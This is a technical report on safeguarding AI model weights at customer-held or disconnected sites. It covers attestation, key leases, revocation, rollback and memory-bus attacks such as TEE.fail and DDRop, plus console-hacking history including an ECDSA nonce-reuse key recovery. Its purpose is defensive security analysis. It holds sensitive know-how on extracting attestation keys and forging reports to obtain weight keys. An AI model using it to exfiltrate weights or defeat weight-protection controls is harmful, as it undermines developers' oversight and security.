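The rule is hard to implement because the decrypted weights are already in the GPU's memory when permission lapses. Wiping the key doesn't remove them, so the program has to overwrite them too. In the Agentic AI Foundation article, Siddique warns that a change of state in the Python kit doesn't prove that a production system has cleared its memory. Python programs often copy data as they run, and the old copies can stay in memory until something else needs the space.

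The host can also prevent the wiping. The hypervisor decides when a CVM gets processor time, and if it pauses the CVM just before the permission ends, the wiping code never runs. The key stays in encrypted memory and the weights stay in the GPU for as long as the power is on. A paused model can't answer prompts, so its use still ends, but the customer has more time to attack the hardware.

### What OPAQUE tested

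According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has tried the exchange on one of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and, separately, on servers with AMD and Intel processors in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are evidence that the protocol works with real chips, but the AMD and Intel servers were in the cloud companies' data centres, so those runs didn't test it against a customer who owns the machine. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. That makes it easier for a developer to match the program to its source code, but it doesn't show whether the hardware is secure.

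All 91 cases in the public suite pass. There are 32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. Siddique says they cover manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from other models. If the levels follow that order, only 12 cases cover custody after release, the subject that matters most at a site the developer can't contact. The suite tests OPAQUE's own code against invented certificate roots and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. The Agentic AI Foundation article describes it as a self-test, "not independent certification".

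In the public demonstration, Siddique ran version 0.28.2 of the kit twice with the same manifest. The broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one because that one wasn't on the accepted list. The broker and the workload were parts of one ordinary Python process, the evidence was synthetic and the key was a placeholder. Anyone can repeat the demonstration on a laptop, but for the same reason it provides no evidence about a chip.

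Even with better tests, a thief who extracted a chip's signing key could sign a report describing a secure machine that doesn't exist. The broker would accept it, because a valid signature proves only that someone used the key. An Agentic AI Foundation article on a related project acknowledges that TEE.fail extracted such keys from fully patched Intel and AMD systems. Attestation assumes an attacker who does not physically possess the machine, according to the same article, but the customer in WCM's main use case does possess it.

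### What a disconnected site lacks

A broker can check a signature or compare two measurements without a network. Its other checks depend on recent information from outside.

Revocation checking is the most obvious gap, because the answers come from Nvidia's online service. Nvidia's *API Documentation* shows a sample answer from September 2024 that was valid for exactly 24 hours, and according to Nvidia's *OCSP Client*, the client software never keeps an answer past its stated expiry. A request can include a random number, which the service repeats to prove that its answer is new. The sample request omits the number, and an operator can carry an answer without one to a disconnected site on a disk. That answer gives the certificate's status only as of the day Nvidia signed it. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to stop using a GPU whose certificate has been revoked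 and get a replacement, but if Nvidia revokes the certificate a week after signing the answer, the operator of the disconnected site won't know to do this.

The site also needs Nvidia's reference measurements for each version of the drivers and firmware it uses. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives commands for downloading them by hand, and the software can read them from a local folder. Nvidia signs the files, so a customer can't alter them undetected, but it can keep old ones. A site that keeps a driver with a known flaw will still pass the check if it also keeps the old file and never learns that Nvidia has withdrawn it. A site that installs a new driver without the matching file can't start the model, but this is only an inconvenience. Nvidia says its online store has the advantage of keeping the measurements outside the customer's possibly compromised systems,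 and an offline site gives up that advantage.

A "local" verifier may still depend on an outside service. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a program that runs on the customer's machine and compares measurements there, but fetches reference values and revocation answers from Nvidia's cloud. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, can also use a local GPU verifier, but Intel says this still relies on Nvidia's service for both kinds of data. For air-gapped sites, Nvidia has a separate product, Trust Outpost, which stores the reference values and revocation answers on the premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it, according to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Somebody still has to bring new data across the air gap, and the quality of the check depends on how often they do.

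Intel and AMD support offline checks of their CPUs in different ways. Intel has a caching service that an administrator can fill by hand. Someone carries a list of the site's processors out, fetches their certificates and security status from Intel, and carries the files back. The status files normally set the next update for about 30 days after issue. AMD ties each processor's certificate to its firmware version, and a site can store the certificate together with AMD's revocation list. After a firmware update, the processor signs with a different key, so someone has to fetch a new certificate before the machine can pass the check again.

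These expiry dates only work with a trustworthy clock. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* explains that Nvidia's software checks the validity period of each certificate. But on an ordinary server the host sets the time, so a customer who turns the clock back a month makes last month's revocation answer valid again. A signed message from the developer can prove, for example, that the date is 5 March or later, but not that it is still 5 March, because the customer could have held the message back for a week. To measure the time between messages, a CVM on Intel TDX or a recent AMD chip can use a counter that the hypervisor can't change, though the counter doesn't record how long the machine was switched off.

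The customer can also replace current data with an older copy, an attack known as rollback. Suppose the developer's list 41 of banned chips leaves out a certain GPU and list 42 includes it. The customer copies the disk while list 41 is current and restores the copy later. List 41 still has a valid signature, so it passes a signature check. The customer can restore an old manifest, an old serving program or a record showing 60 days of permission left in the same way. A counter in tamper-resistant hardware that can only go up prevents this. Each new list has a higher number, and the machine rejects any list with a number below the counter. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent rollback, because the customer can restore the encrypted data without reading it.

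### Four ways to supply the key

One option is to put the key broker on site, inside a hardware security module (HSM). The developer loads the weight key into the module before shipping it, and the module can have its own battery-powered clock and a counter that only goes up. The module should check the attestation itself, because a customer could tamper with an ordinary server that did the checking and told the module when to release the key. The module can also hold a list of the exact chips at that site and reject all others, which makes a signing key stolen from a processor elsewhere useless. Such a strict list is harder to use in a public cloud, which has thousands of interchangeable machines. Nvidia's template leaves the broker's location and the type of key store to each deployment, and it treats external key management as the operator's choice, outside the released product.

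The developer can instead grant a key lease, which expires unless renewed. Renewals are easy to send over a network, but at a disconnected site someone has to carry each one in, unless the site allows a data diode, a link that physically passes data in only one direction. A machine behind an inward diode can't send out a challenge, so each renewal needs a serial number and a date, and the machine needs a protected counter to reject old renewals.

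Couriers can also carry the keys, but this is awkward because the broker seals the weight key to a transport key that exists only inside the running CVM. The courier has to take the CVM's evidence to the broker and return with the sealed key. If the machine restarts in the meantime, it loses the transport key and can't open the sealed key. A courier who brings a portable broker can do the whole exchange in one visit. During the visit, the courier can also deliver new revocation data and look for signs of tampering.

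The remaining option is for the developer to install the encrypted weights before shipping the machine and lock their key to a security chip inside it. The site then needs no broker, and the developer can inspect the hardware thoroughly before it ships. But the software, reference measurements and revocation data start going out of date the day the machine ships. One way to deal with this is to swap the whole machine, as Cirrascale offers to do when a permanently disconnected customer wants a new model.

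| Design | After a power cut | How the developer withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|
| Broker in an HSM on site | The model restarts without help | Someone has to update or remove the module |
| Time-limited lease | The model restarts only if the site also stores the key | The developer stops renewing |
| Keys carried by courier | The model waits for a visit | The developer sends no more keys, but a running machine continues |
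| Machine loaded before shipping | The model restarts without help | The developer has to get the machine back |

A developer can combine these designs. For a site that accepts a visit every month or so, an HSM that enforces a lease looks best. It lets the model restart after a power cut only while the lease is valid, and it stores the expiry date where the customer can't replace it with an older copy. The customer still physically holds the HSM, so the lease is only as secure as the module's casing and circuits.

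### Leases of 30 minutes, 7 days and 90 days

Suppose each renewal restarts a lease of length L, and renewals arrive at intervals of r. If the developer revokes a site just after a renewal, the site can keep running for the full L, but it has only L − r left if the link fails just before a renewal is due.

| Lease | Renewal | Longest a revoked site can go on | Outage the site is sure to survive |
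|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Every minute | 30 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 7 days | Every day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 90 days | Every 30 days | 90 days | 60 days |

If a developer decides at noon on 1 March to cut off a customer whose machine has just renewed its lease, the model stops by 12:30 under the 30-minute lease. It can run until 8 March under the 7-day lease and until 30 May under the 90-day lease. The developer must first find a reason to act, which may take much longer than the lease if it can't see how the customer uses the model.

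If an honest customer loses its connection for ten days, the 30-minute lease leaves it without the model for nearly the whole time. The 7-day lease leaves it without the model for three to four days, depending on when the last renewal arrived. The 90-day lease causes no interruption.

At an air-gapped site without a diode, every renewal requires a visit. The 90-day schedule in the table requires about 12 visits a year, and the 7-day schedule requires 365. Weekly visits would reduce the 7-day schedule's total to 52, but the model would then switch off if a courier arrived an hour late. A 30-minute lease is not feasible at such a site.

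More frequent renewals bring the last two columns of the table closer together, but the outage that an honest site is sure to survive (S) can't be longer than the longest time a revoked site can keep running (D). A missing renewal can mean that a cable has broken, that the developer has refused to renew, or that the customer has unplugged the cable to keep a stop order out. The machine receives nothing in all three cases, so it has to respond the same way. If it can run for S without contact during an honest outage, it can also run for S after a revocation.

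Instant revocation requires D to be zero. S is then zero too, so the model stops as soon as a message is late. Unlimited independence requires S to be infinite, which makes D infinite and lets a revoked site run the model forever. Every lease is a compromise between fast revocation and independence. Better cryptography won't change that, because it can't deliver messages to a disconnected site.

If a site with a 90-day lease has a working connection, the developer could send a signed stop order that shuts down the model within seconds. Stop orders are useful because many revocations will concern a faulty chip or a software bug, and an honest customer will let the order through. But a customer that wants to keep the model will block the order, and the model will run until the lease ends. Staff on site can switch off a machine without a network, but the customer can lock them out too.

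### When the machine restarts

A 90-day lease keeps a machine running for 90 days only if the power stays on or the machine can get its key again after a restart. An on-site HSM can supply the key, but it should repeat the attestation first, which requires an unexpired revocation response. Nvidia's template requires a system to refuse to start with expired data, and the sample response in Nvidia's documentation is valid for one day. Under those terms, a site that lost contact on Monday morning could keep running until its lease ended but could not restart a GPU server after Tuesday morning.

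The age limit on revocation data is in effect a second lease, with the same trade-off. If the developer accepts data up to 30 days old, the site can recover from a power cut at any time in its first month offline, but a GPU that Nvidia revoked on the second day can keep passing the check for the rest of that month. The developer might accept this for a GPU whose serial number it recorded before delivery, and require newer data for a replacement part. If it sets no separate limit and follows the expiry dates in the files, a brief power cut on the third day can end a 90-day lease.

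## TEE.fail and the limits of memory encryption

Key leases and revocation lists help only if a signed attestation report comes from a protected machine. In October 2025, researchers mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract a signing key from a fully updated Intel server. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a customer has when it runs a model in its own building.

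### How the attack worked

A server's memory modules plug into slots on the motherboard, so everything the processor stores in them crosses exposed electrical contacts. An interposer sits between a module and its slot and copies that traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building one for DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts. The team recorded the signals on an outdated logic analyser, a laboratory instrument not designed for this job. Earlier research had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000.

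The traffic was encrypted, and the interposer could capture only one memory channel. Intel's processors need at least eight DDR5 modules, with 16 channels in total, to turn on TDX, so most data would have bypassed the interposer. The researchers worked out how the processor spreads data over the modules, then changed the operating system kernel to place the data they wanted on the module they were monitoring. They also had to force that data out of the processor's cache and control the protected program closely enough to match each recording to a step in it.

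The attacker therefore needs both control of the host's software and physical access to the inside of the server. A customer that owns and administers its server has both, while a cloud technician with only physical access would need help from a colleague who controls that software.

Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. On Intel, both SGX and TDX attestation depend on a single Intel-signed program, which holds a key that Intel has certified for that machine. The researchers recovered this key by watching the program produce one signature. They could then approve their own signing keys and sign a report describing any protected machine they chose. Intel's service gave an "UpToDate" rating to the machine they took the key from.

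On AMD, the researchers took signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a CVM. The OpenSSL code they attacked takes the same time whatever the key is, which keeps its timing from revealing the key but doesn't hide its memory traffic. AMD's newest processors stop the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory, but an interposer on the memory bus can still read it. The researchers don't report taking AMD's attestation key, so the Agentic AI Foundation article seems to overstate the result when it credits TEE.fail with attestation keys from both Intel and AMD. A likely reason for the difference, given in Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026), is that Intel's attestation key is held in main memory, where an interposer can reach it.

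### Why encrypted memory leaks

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory deterministically, which means that the same data, stored at the same address under the same key, always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a protected program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address, where "yes" encrypts to 7F3A and "no" to C19D. An observer on the wires sees the program write:

C19D, C19D, 7F3A, C19D

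Without breaking the cipher, the observer can tell that only the third answer was different. An observer who also knows that the program always starts with "no" can use the ciphertexts as a codebook to read all four answers and every later one. Real memory encryption works on 16-byte blocks, so the codebook can be much longer, but the principle is the same.

The Intel key leaked in a similar way. To make a signature, the program generates a secret number, splits it into groups of a few bits, and uses each group to pick an entry from a small table in memory. The researchers matched the encrypted entry the program read to one they had already seen, which gave them that group of bits. Anyone who learns the secret number behind a signature can calculate the signing key.

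The weights are a poor target for this method. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights and has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, far too many for a codebook. A program that serves a model also doesn't need to keep rewriting the weights. The risk is greater for the small secrets that unlock them.

Deterministic encryption has another weakness if the attacker can change the traffic as well as read it. Suppose the program has just changed its answer from "no" to "yes". In a replay attack, the attacker puts back the old ciphertext, C19D, which the processor decrypts to "no" because it cannot detect that the value is out of date. If the attacker instead writes an invented value such as 1234, it will probably decrypt to nonsense, which a processor that doesn't check the integrity of its memory will use anyway.

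Two slightly earlier attacks used these weaknesses on DDR4, the previous type of memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only read the memory traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interfered with the traffic so that two addresses led to the same place in memory. Keysight (2025) put the cost of the interposers used in these attacks at $50 to $1,000. According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), both attacks were specific to third-generation Xeon platforms. For a few weeks, it seemed that newer servers might still be safe, because DDR5 is faster and harder to tap.

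### Two ways to lose the weights

An attacker can use an interposer to read a private key from a genuine protected machine. Chuang and colleagues did this to Secret, a blockchain system that keeps its users' data private. They took a key directly from one machine's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network, without forging any attestation. A CVM that receives a model's weights also holds a private key, the transport key that opens the sealed weight key. An attacker who read the transport key could unseal the weight key and decrypt the weights. But the attacker would need to have an interposer in the machine that receives the weights at the right time.

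The attacker can also use a stolen attestation key to get the key that decrypts the weights from a remote key broker. The attacker forges an attestation report that contains a transport key they made. The broker encrypts the weight key with that transport key, so the attacker can decrypt it on an ordinary, unprotected computer. The interposer doesn't have to be attached to the developer's servers, because the attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use that key until someone notices and revokes it.

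This second danger is worse for a developer with many sites, because one stolen key can threaten any broker that accepts every genuine Intel chip. BuilderNet, for example, is a part of the Ethereum blockchain system that uses TDX and processes millions of dollars of value a month. Chuang and colleagues found that a dishonest operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without being detected.

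Also requiring a report from the GPU doesn't fix this, because the program that should confirm which GPU signed it runs inside the CVM, and in this attack there is no CVM. The researchers presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, which didn't require breaking the GPU or stealing a key from it. They then ran two applications without TEE protection, a programming notebook host and a front end for a language model, and both passed Nvidia's attestation.

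### What Intel and AMD promise

Intel replied on 28 October 2025 that the research "does not change" its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, says AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption engine of existing processors with a microcode update, so it couldn't have offered a quick fix anyway.

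Intel (2026) describes what its memory protection should do for SGX and TDX. The paper covers an ordinary mode and a stronger one that attaches a cryptographic check value to each 64-byte line of memory.

| Protection | Against software | Against physical attack, ordinary mode | Against physical attack, with check values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
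| Preventing replay | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" secrecy means that the encryption protects against someone who sees the ciphertext only once, for example by stealing a memory module, but not against someone who watches the ciphertext change.

The exclusion is reasonable for a processor sold to cloud companies, which physically secure their data centers, but it becomes a problem when other companies use the processor to protect data from whoever owns the building. Chuang and colleagues found this problem in blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation. A developer that puts its weights in a customer's server room has a similar problem, although it knows who the customer is and has a contract with them.

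Other people's descriptions of the technology also tend to omit these limits. Asad and Grunseid, for instance, write that the hardware detects tampering by replay, but Intel promises this only against software attacks. A buyer could also easily misread one of Intel's own claims. *Breaking the Root of Trust* states that nobody outside Intel has found a successful attack on foundational guarantees, such as confidential computing isolation, on its latest platforms. That claim excludes side-channel attacks such as TEE.fail, which is also physical. Yet Intel's own notice lists Xeon 6 among the processors that TEE.fail applies to.

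### Attacks and hardware changes in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) presents an interposer that removes some of TEE.fail's practical drawbacks. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down, which a careful operator might notice. The DDRop interposer is a small board that works at full speed and that an attacker can install in minutes. It drops selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The researchers compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook whose pages have no numbers or dates.

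DDRop works against Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. Like TEE.fail, it requires control of the server's software (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues forged attestation reports and switched a running CVM into debug mode, which lets developers inspect a virtual machine from outside. Debug mode is more worrying for weights than a codebook because it could expose large amounts of memory at once.

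Several other attacks of 2026 needed no interposer:

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation. The seed is stored in the chip's fuses, so a firmware update probably can't replace one that an attacker has already copied.
- *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can redirect traffic inside an AMD processor while the processor sets up its protections. The hypervisor can then read and change a CVM's memory or forge valid attestation reports.
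- *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software on AMD processors can recover CVM data left in the cache.
- *TDXRay* (2026) describes how a host can recover users' prompts from a CVM on a recent Intel processor by tracking which parts of its memory the program uses. This harms the users, but it doesn't reveal the weights.

Chipmakers do take responsibility for defending against attacks by malicious host software, and they can often issue patches. But a customer that controls the machine may also control when to install them.

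Other researchers attacked GPU memory with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of memory. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, discusses two such attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. GeForge used an RTX 3060, a gaming card, to gain full control of the host computer. *GPUBreach* (2026) also uses Rowhammer to gain higher privileges on a GPU. These results matter to a cloud company that rents out GPUs, but a customer with its own server already controls the host. None of these attacks read weights from a data-centre GPU in confidential mode.

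Sources disagree on whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips encrypt their memory. The 2025 paper *Confidential LLM Inference* said that they do, unlike Hopper chips. *CloakLM* (2026) states that neither generation does, because encrypting every memory access would slow the model too much, and that the weights are stored unencrypted behind access controls. *CloakLM*'s account of the hardware may be inexact, since it also describes the links between GPUs as encrypted without distinguishing the two generations, although Hopper leaves them unencrypted. Until Nvidia clarifies whether Blackwell encrypts its memory, a developer should assume that the sealed chip package, not encryption, protects the weights from a physical probe on both generations.

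The new hardware that Nvidia and AMD have announced doesn't address the interposer. Nvidia's Rubin generation extends encryption to a whole rack of GPUs, according to VentureBeat, but this doesn't by itself add replay protection to the memory of an Intel or AMD processor. AMD announced tamper-resistant silicon in November 2026, but *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) suggests that it is for Versal chips, which are reprogrammable, and not for AMD's server processors.

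### What this means for Google's Gemini server

Google Cloud says the server it certifies for the connected edition of Gemini has Xeon Platinum 8592+ processors. These are fifth-generation Xeons, which the TEE.fail researchers tested and Intel's notice covers. The server also uses DDR5 memory, and its attestation relies on the same Intel system whose key the researchers stole. Google lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons in its air-gapped racks too. Intel's notice would still apply if Google moved the product to Xeon 6.

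This doesn't show that anyone has stolen Gemini's weights, or that the published attack would work on this product unchanged. The researchers modified the host's kernel, whereas a customer would have to get around Google's software without alerting Google. A TEE.fail-style interposer would also slow the memory, so Google could check for servers running below their rated speed, although that check wouldn't detect DDRop.

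Most of the running model is in the GPUs, whose memory TEE.fail doesn't read. But if Google's key broker accepted a forged report, the attacker could decrypt the weights on another machine without reading the GPUs' memory. Whether a forged report would be enough depends on what else Google checks. Google could use the details that Google Cloud collects from the customer before installation to recognise the processors it expects and refuse others, but it doesn't say whether it does.

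Recognising the processors would stop a customer from using a key stolen from some other Xeon, but not one stolen from the registered server. The customer could take that key before Google's technician arrives. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset a machine's SGX identity when they deploy it, so that secrets taken earlier become useless. Google could make this reset part of the technician's visit, though its public instructions don't mention it.

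Shutting the server down to fit an interposer after the visit would interrupt the heartbeat, but so would an ordinary power cut. A forged machine with the right key might also be able to answer the heartbeat.

Google may have defences it hasn't published. On the public evidence, Intel's attestation protects well against a thief who gets into the customer's network, but much less well against a customer with a skilled hardware team and a motive to attack.

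### Registering each machine

Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a simple way for a broker to accept only approved processors instead of any genuine one. Each processor has a unique identifier, which the chip maker's certificates tie to its attestation key. The organisation responsible for a machine signs a separate certificate containing that identifier. The broker checks the ordinary attestation, then checks that the processor's identifier matches the one in the organisation's certificate. A key stolen from a different processor comes with the wrong identifier, so the broker rejects it. The check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The organisation can also withdraw a machine's certificate immediately, without waiting for Intel or AMD to act.

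Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Because the format has no built-in way to revoke a statement, Bronk et al. recommend a shorter validity period than the five years Intel's tool sets by default. AMD lets registered cloud providers use an attestation key that identifies the provider, but Sakurai doubts that other organisations can get one.

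These schemes are useful for a partner's cloud, where the developer wants to know that a machine belongs to Amazon or Google and not to a stranger who bought the same processor. At a customer's site, a statement of ownership only confirms that the machine belongs to the customer, who is the party the developer is worried about. The developer would do better to inspect each machine and sign its certificate. Even then, Sakurai's design assumes that attackers can't physically reach the registered machines, but a host always can.

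### Binding attestation to a site

Attestation shows which software is running but not where. As a result, a user's computer can check a legitimate server and still end up encrypting its data to a malicious one, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately, among others.

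One response is to tie the CVM to a security chip in the host that the cloud provider vouches for. Sakurai reports that a query to such a chip takes about half a second and that these chips have had flaws too. The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further by keeping a public register of processors and their locations. Members may have to visit a machine in person or fit it with tamper-evident radio tags, and adding a machine requires a majority vote. Chuang and colleagues, who disclosed TEE.fail, say that operators of TEE systems seem to have moved towards checks of this kind since the disclosure.

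Knowing a server's location helps when the server is supposed to be somewhere safe. It would let Anthropic confirm that Claude's weights were going to an Amazon data centre and not to a technician's garage, but it wouldn't protect the weights from Amazon. If the server is supposed to be in the customer's basement, even perfect proof of its location wouldn't protect the weights from the customer.

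### Sealed cases and guards

A tamper-detecting case guards against the host more directly. Sensors detect when someone opens or drills into it, and a battery-powered circuit erases the keys even if the server is unplugged. Hardware security modules already work this way, but they are small and need little maintenance. Google's Gemini server weighs 113 kg, draws up to 11 kW and needs a constant flow of cooling air. Its memory, fans and drives sometimes need replacing. Every repair would erase the keys and require a visit from someone the developer trusts, and the customer would be without its model until then.

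The seal also has to enclose the memory slots. A tamper-resistant key module beside an ordinary server can check the server's identity and withhold a key if the check fails, but once it releases the key, the server's memory is exposed again. Soldering the memory to the board or building it into the processor package would remove the slot that makes an interposer easy to fit, but would also make a failed memory chip much more expensive to replace.

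Guards may be the most effective countermeasure available now, provided that they don't answer to the host. At an AWS AI Factory with permanent Amazon staff, Amazon could monitor the site with cameras and require two people to be present whenever someone opens a server. That would make it hard for the customer to install an interposer unnoticed. The cost is easier to justify for thousands of accelerators than for one server in a bank.

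### Integrity checks in memory

Intel's stronger mode calculates a short check value from each encrypted line of memory, its address and a secret key, then stores the value with the data. When the processor reads the line back, it recalculates the value and reports an error if the two differ. Intel gives the length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others, so a forged line would pass by chance about once in several hundred million attempts. The check values take up space otherwise used for error correction, which makes the server somewhat less reliable.

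This mode would not have stopped TEE.fail, which only read the traffic. It doesn't prevent replay either, because an attacker who discards a new line together with its new check value leaves the old line and its matching check value in memory.

To prevent replay, the processor has to track which version of each line is the latest, usually with a counter that goes up with each write. Mixing the counter into the encryption also stops repeated data from producing the same ciphertext. Google's server has 2 TB of memory, or about 34 billion lines, so eight-byte counters would fill an eighth of it. The processor would have to protect the counters from replay too, with further layers of checks that end in a value stored on the chip, so every memory access could require several additional ones.

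Intel sold processors with this kind of protection for years. The original SGX, on desktop and laptop chips, varied its encryption with every write, but Intel dropped it, partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues link the change to the goal of expanding encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. As of 2026, Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Software can help a little in the meantime. Intel suggests adding random values to sensitive data and changing them on every write, but this takes extra storage and protects only programs that are rewritten to do it. A future processor might apply the old, slower protection to a few hundred megabytes of memory and use ordinary encryption for the rest. That region would be far too small for a frontier model but large enough for the attestation key, the transport key and the settings that control debug mode, which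 are the most useful targets for a thief using TEE.fail or DDRop.

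## Games consoles and film encryption

For more than 20 years, makers of games consoles and film players have tried to guard a few small keys inside a chip without trusting the rest of the machine. The machines belong to the people they want to keep out. A console maker wants the machine to refuse copied games, and a film studio wants a player to show a film without giving the owner a copy. In both cases the keys have to be in a machine in the owner's home, just as the key to a model's weights has to be in a server at the customer's site.

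### The original Xbox

Microsoft released the first Xbox in 2001 with the same 128-bit key in every console. The key was in 512 bytes of start-up code inside the southbridge, a chip that links the processor to the drives and controllers. When the console started, the processor ran this code, which used the key to decrypt a bootloader from an ordinary memory chip. The bootloader decrypted the operating system, which checked each game. Owners could read or replace the memory chip, but without the key they couldn't write a bootloader that the console would accept. Microsoft also put a decoy start-up program in the memory chip, with the wrong keys and a slightly altered cipher.

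In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Huang (2002) explains how he found the key as a graduate student at MIT. He overwrote part of the decoy, saw that the console still started, and concluded that the real code was elsewhere. Cutting open the southbridge would have required an electron microscope. Tapping the main memory would have required more than 128 simultaneous connections and would not have revealed the key, because Microsoft had written the code to keep it out of main memory.

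But the key travelled unencrypted from the southbridge towards the processor, over a bus with only ten signals. Microsoft apparently assumed that the bus was too fast to tap. Commercial equipment for reading it cost at least $25,000. Huang designed a small circuit board, soldered it to the bus and recorded the traffic with a programmable chip left over from his thesis work. He then tried each run of 16 bytes in the recording as the key until one worked. The project took three weeks of his spare time, and he estimated that each board cost about $50.

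As The Register's *MIT grad student shows how to read Xbox security key* put it, "if you've got one, you've got them all."

Huang's memo also describes a flaw that made the key unnecessary. Before decrypting anything, the console followed a list of unencrypted set-up commands in the ordinary memory chip. Another hacker, known as visor, realised that changing these commands could make the console skip decryption and run the owner's own code. Microsoft had also made the memory chip easy to replace. According to XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, the console could start from an external chip because this was the cheapest way to program new consoles in the factory.

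Huang recommended that Microsoft use digital signatures. The console would contain only a public key, which can check a signature but not make one, and the private key would stay at Microsoft. An owner who read every secret in the console still couldn't sign a program. Signatures would control which programs the console runs, but Huang acknowledged that they wouldn't stop an owner from reading the software. A developer that wants to keep its model's weights secret therefore needs another way to stop the hardware's owner from reading them.

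### How two signatures revealed Sony's key

Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, used signatures of this kind, along with a hypervisor, encrypted storage and an isolated processor core for security work. These protections lasted about four years. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow presented its attack in a talk, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010).

The group first obtained decryption keys through a bug in the code that handled revocation. When the console started, one of its protected programs copied in a list of revoked software, using the length given in the list. The group supplied a list with a false length, which overwrote the program's code and gave the group control of the program.

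The group then showed how to calculate the private key that Sony used to sign software, although that key had never been in any console. Sony used a standard signature method called ECDSA. The signer has a private key *k* and computes a fingerprint *e* of the program. For each signature, the signer also picks a fresh random number *m*, which must stay secret. *G* is a public point on an elliptic curve, and *mG* is the point reached by adding *G* to itself *m* times. The signature is a pair of numbers, *R* and *S*:

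*R* = the x-coordinate of *mG*

*S* = (*e* + *kR*) / *m*

Anyone can see *e*, *R* and *S*, but nobody knows a practical way to compute *m* from *R*. The second equation therefore has two unknowns, *k* and *m*, and an attacker can't solve it.

Suppose the signer uses the same *m* for two programs. *R* depends only on *m* and public values, so it is also the same both times, and the attacker has two equations with the same two unknowns:

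*S*<sub>1</sub> = (*e*<sub>1</sub> + *kR*) / *m*

*S*<sub>2</sub> = (*e*<sub>2</sub> + *kR*) / *m*

Subtracting the second from the first removes *kR*, and the rest follows:

*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub> = (*e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>) / *m*

*m* = (*e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>) / (*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub>)

*k* = (*mS*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>1</sub>) / *R*

For example, let *k* be 7, *m* be 5 and *R* be 4, and let the two fingerprints be 12 and 2. The signatures are then (12 + 28) / 5 = 8 and (2 + 28) / 5 = 6. The attacker calculates *m* as (12 − 2) / (8 − 6) = 5, and *k* as (5 × 8 − 12) / 4 = 7. Real values are dozens of digits long and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, but the steps are the same. (The last equation also explains why the TEE.fail researchers needed only one signature: they learned *m* by watching the memory.)

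Prado's *Breaking the console* reports that Sony used the same *m* in every signature. Four days after the talk, George Hotz, a hacker known for his work on the iPhone, published the console's root key, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). Anyone could now sign software that a PlayStation 3 would accept as Sony's. Sony sued Hotz and later settled, but it couldn't easily revoke the key because the consoles' whole chain of checks depended on it.

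The group thought the PlayStation 3 lasted four years because hobbyists had little reason to attack it. Until 2009, every model let its owner install Linux. Sony left Linux out of a new model that year and later removed it from the older ones. The group counted 12 months from the closing of the console to its defeat. Most of the other devices in its comparison had also lasted a year or less, from one day for the iPad to 12 months for the GameCube and the Xbox 360. The explanation reflects well on hobbyists, including the group itself, but the dates are consistent with it.

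### Twelve years for the Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One, launched in 2013, uses a custom chip made with AMD. Tony Chen, who worked on its security, described the design in a public talk (Chen (2019), *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*). Microsoft assumed that the owner could tamper with anything outside the main chip, so it designed the console not to trust data from the flash memory, the hard drive or even the main memory.

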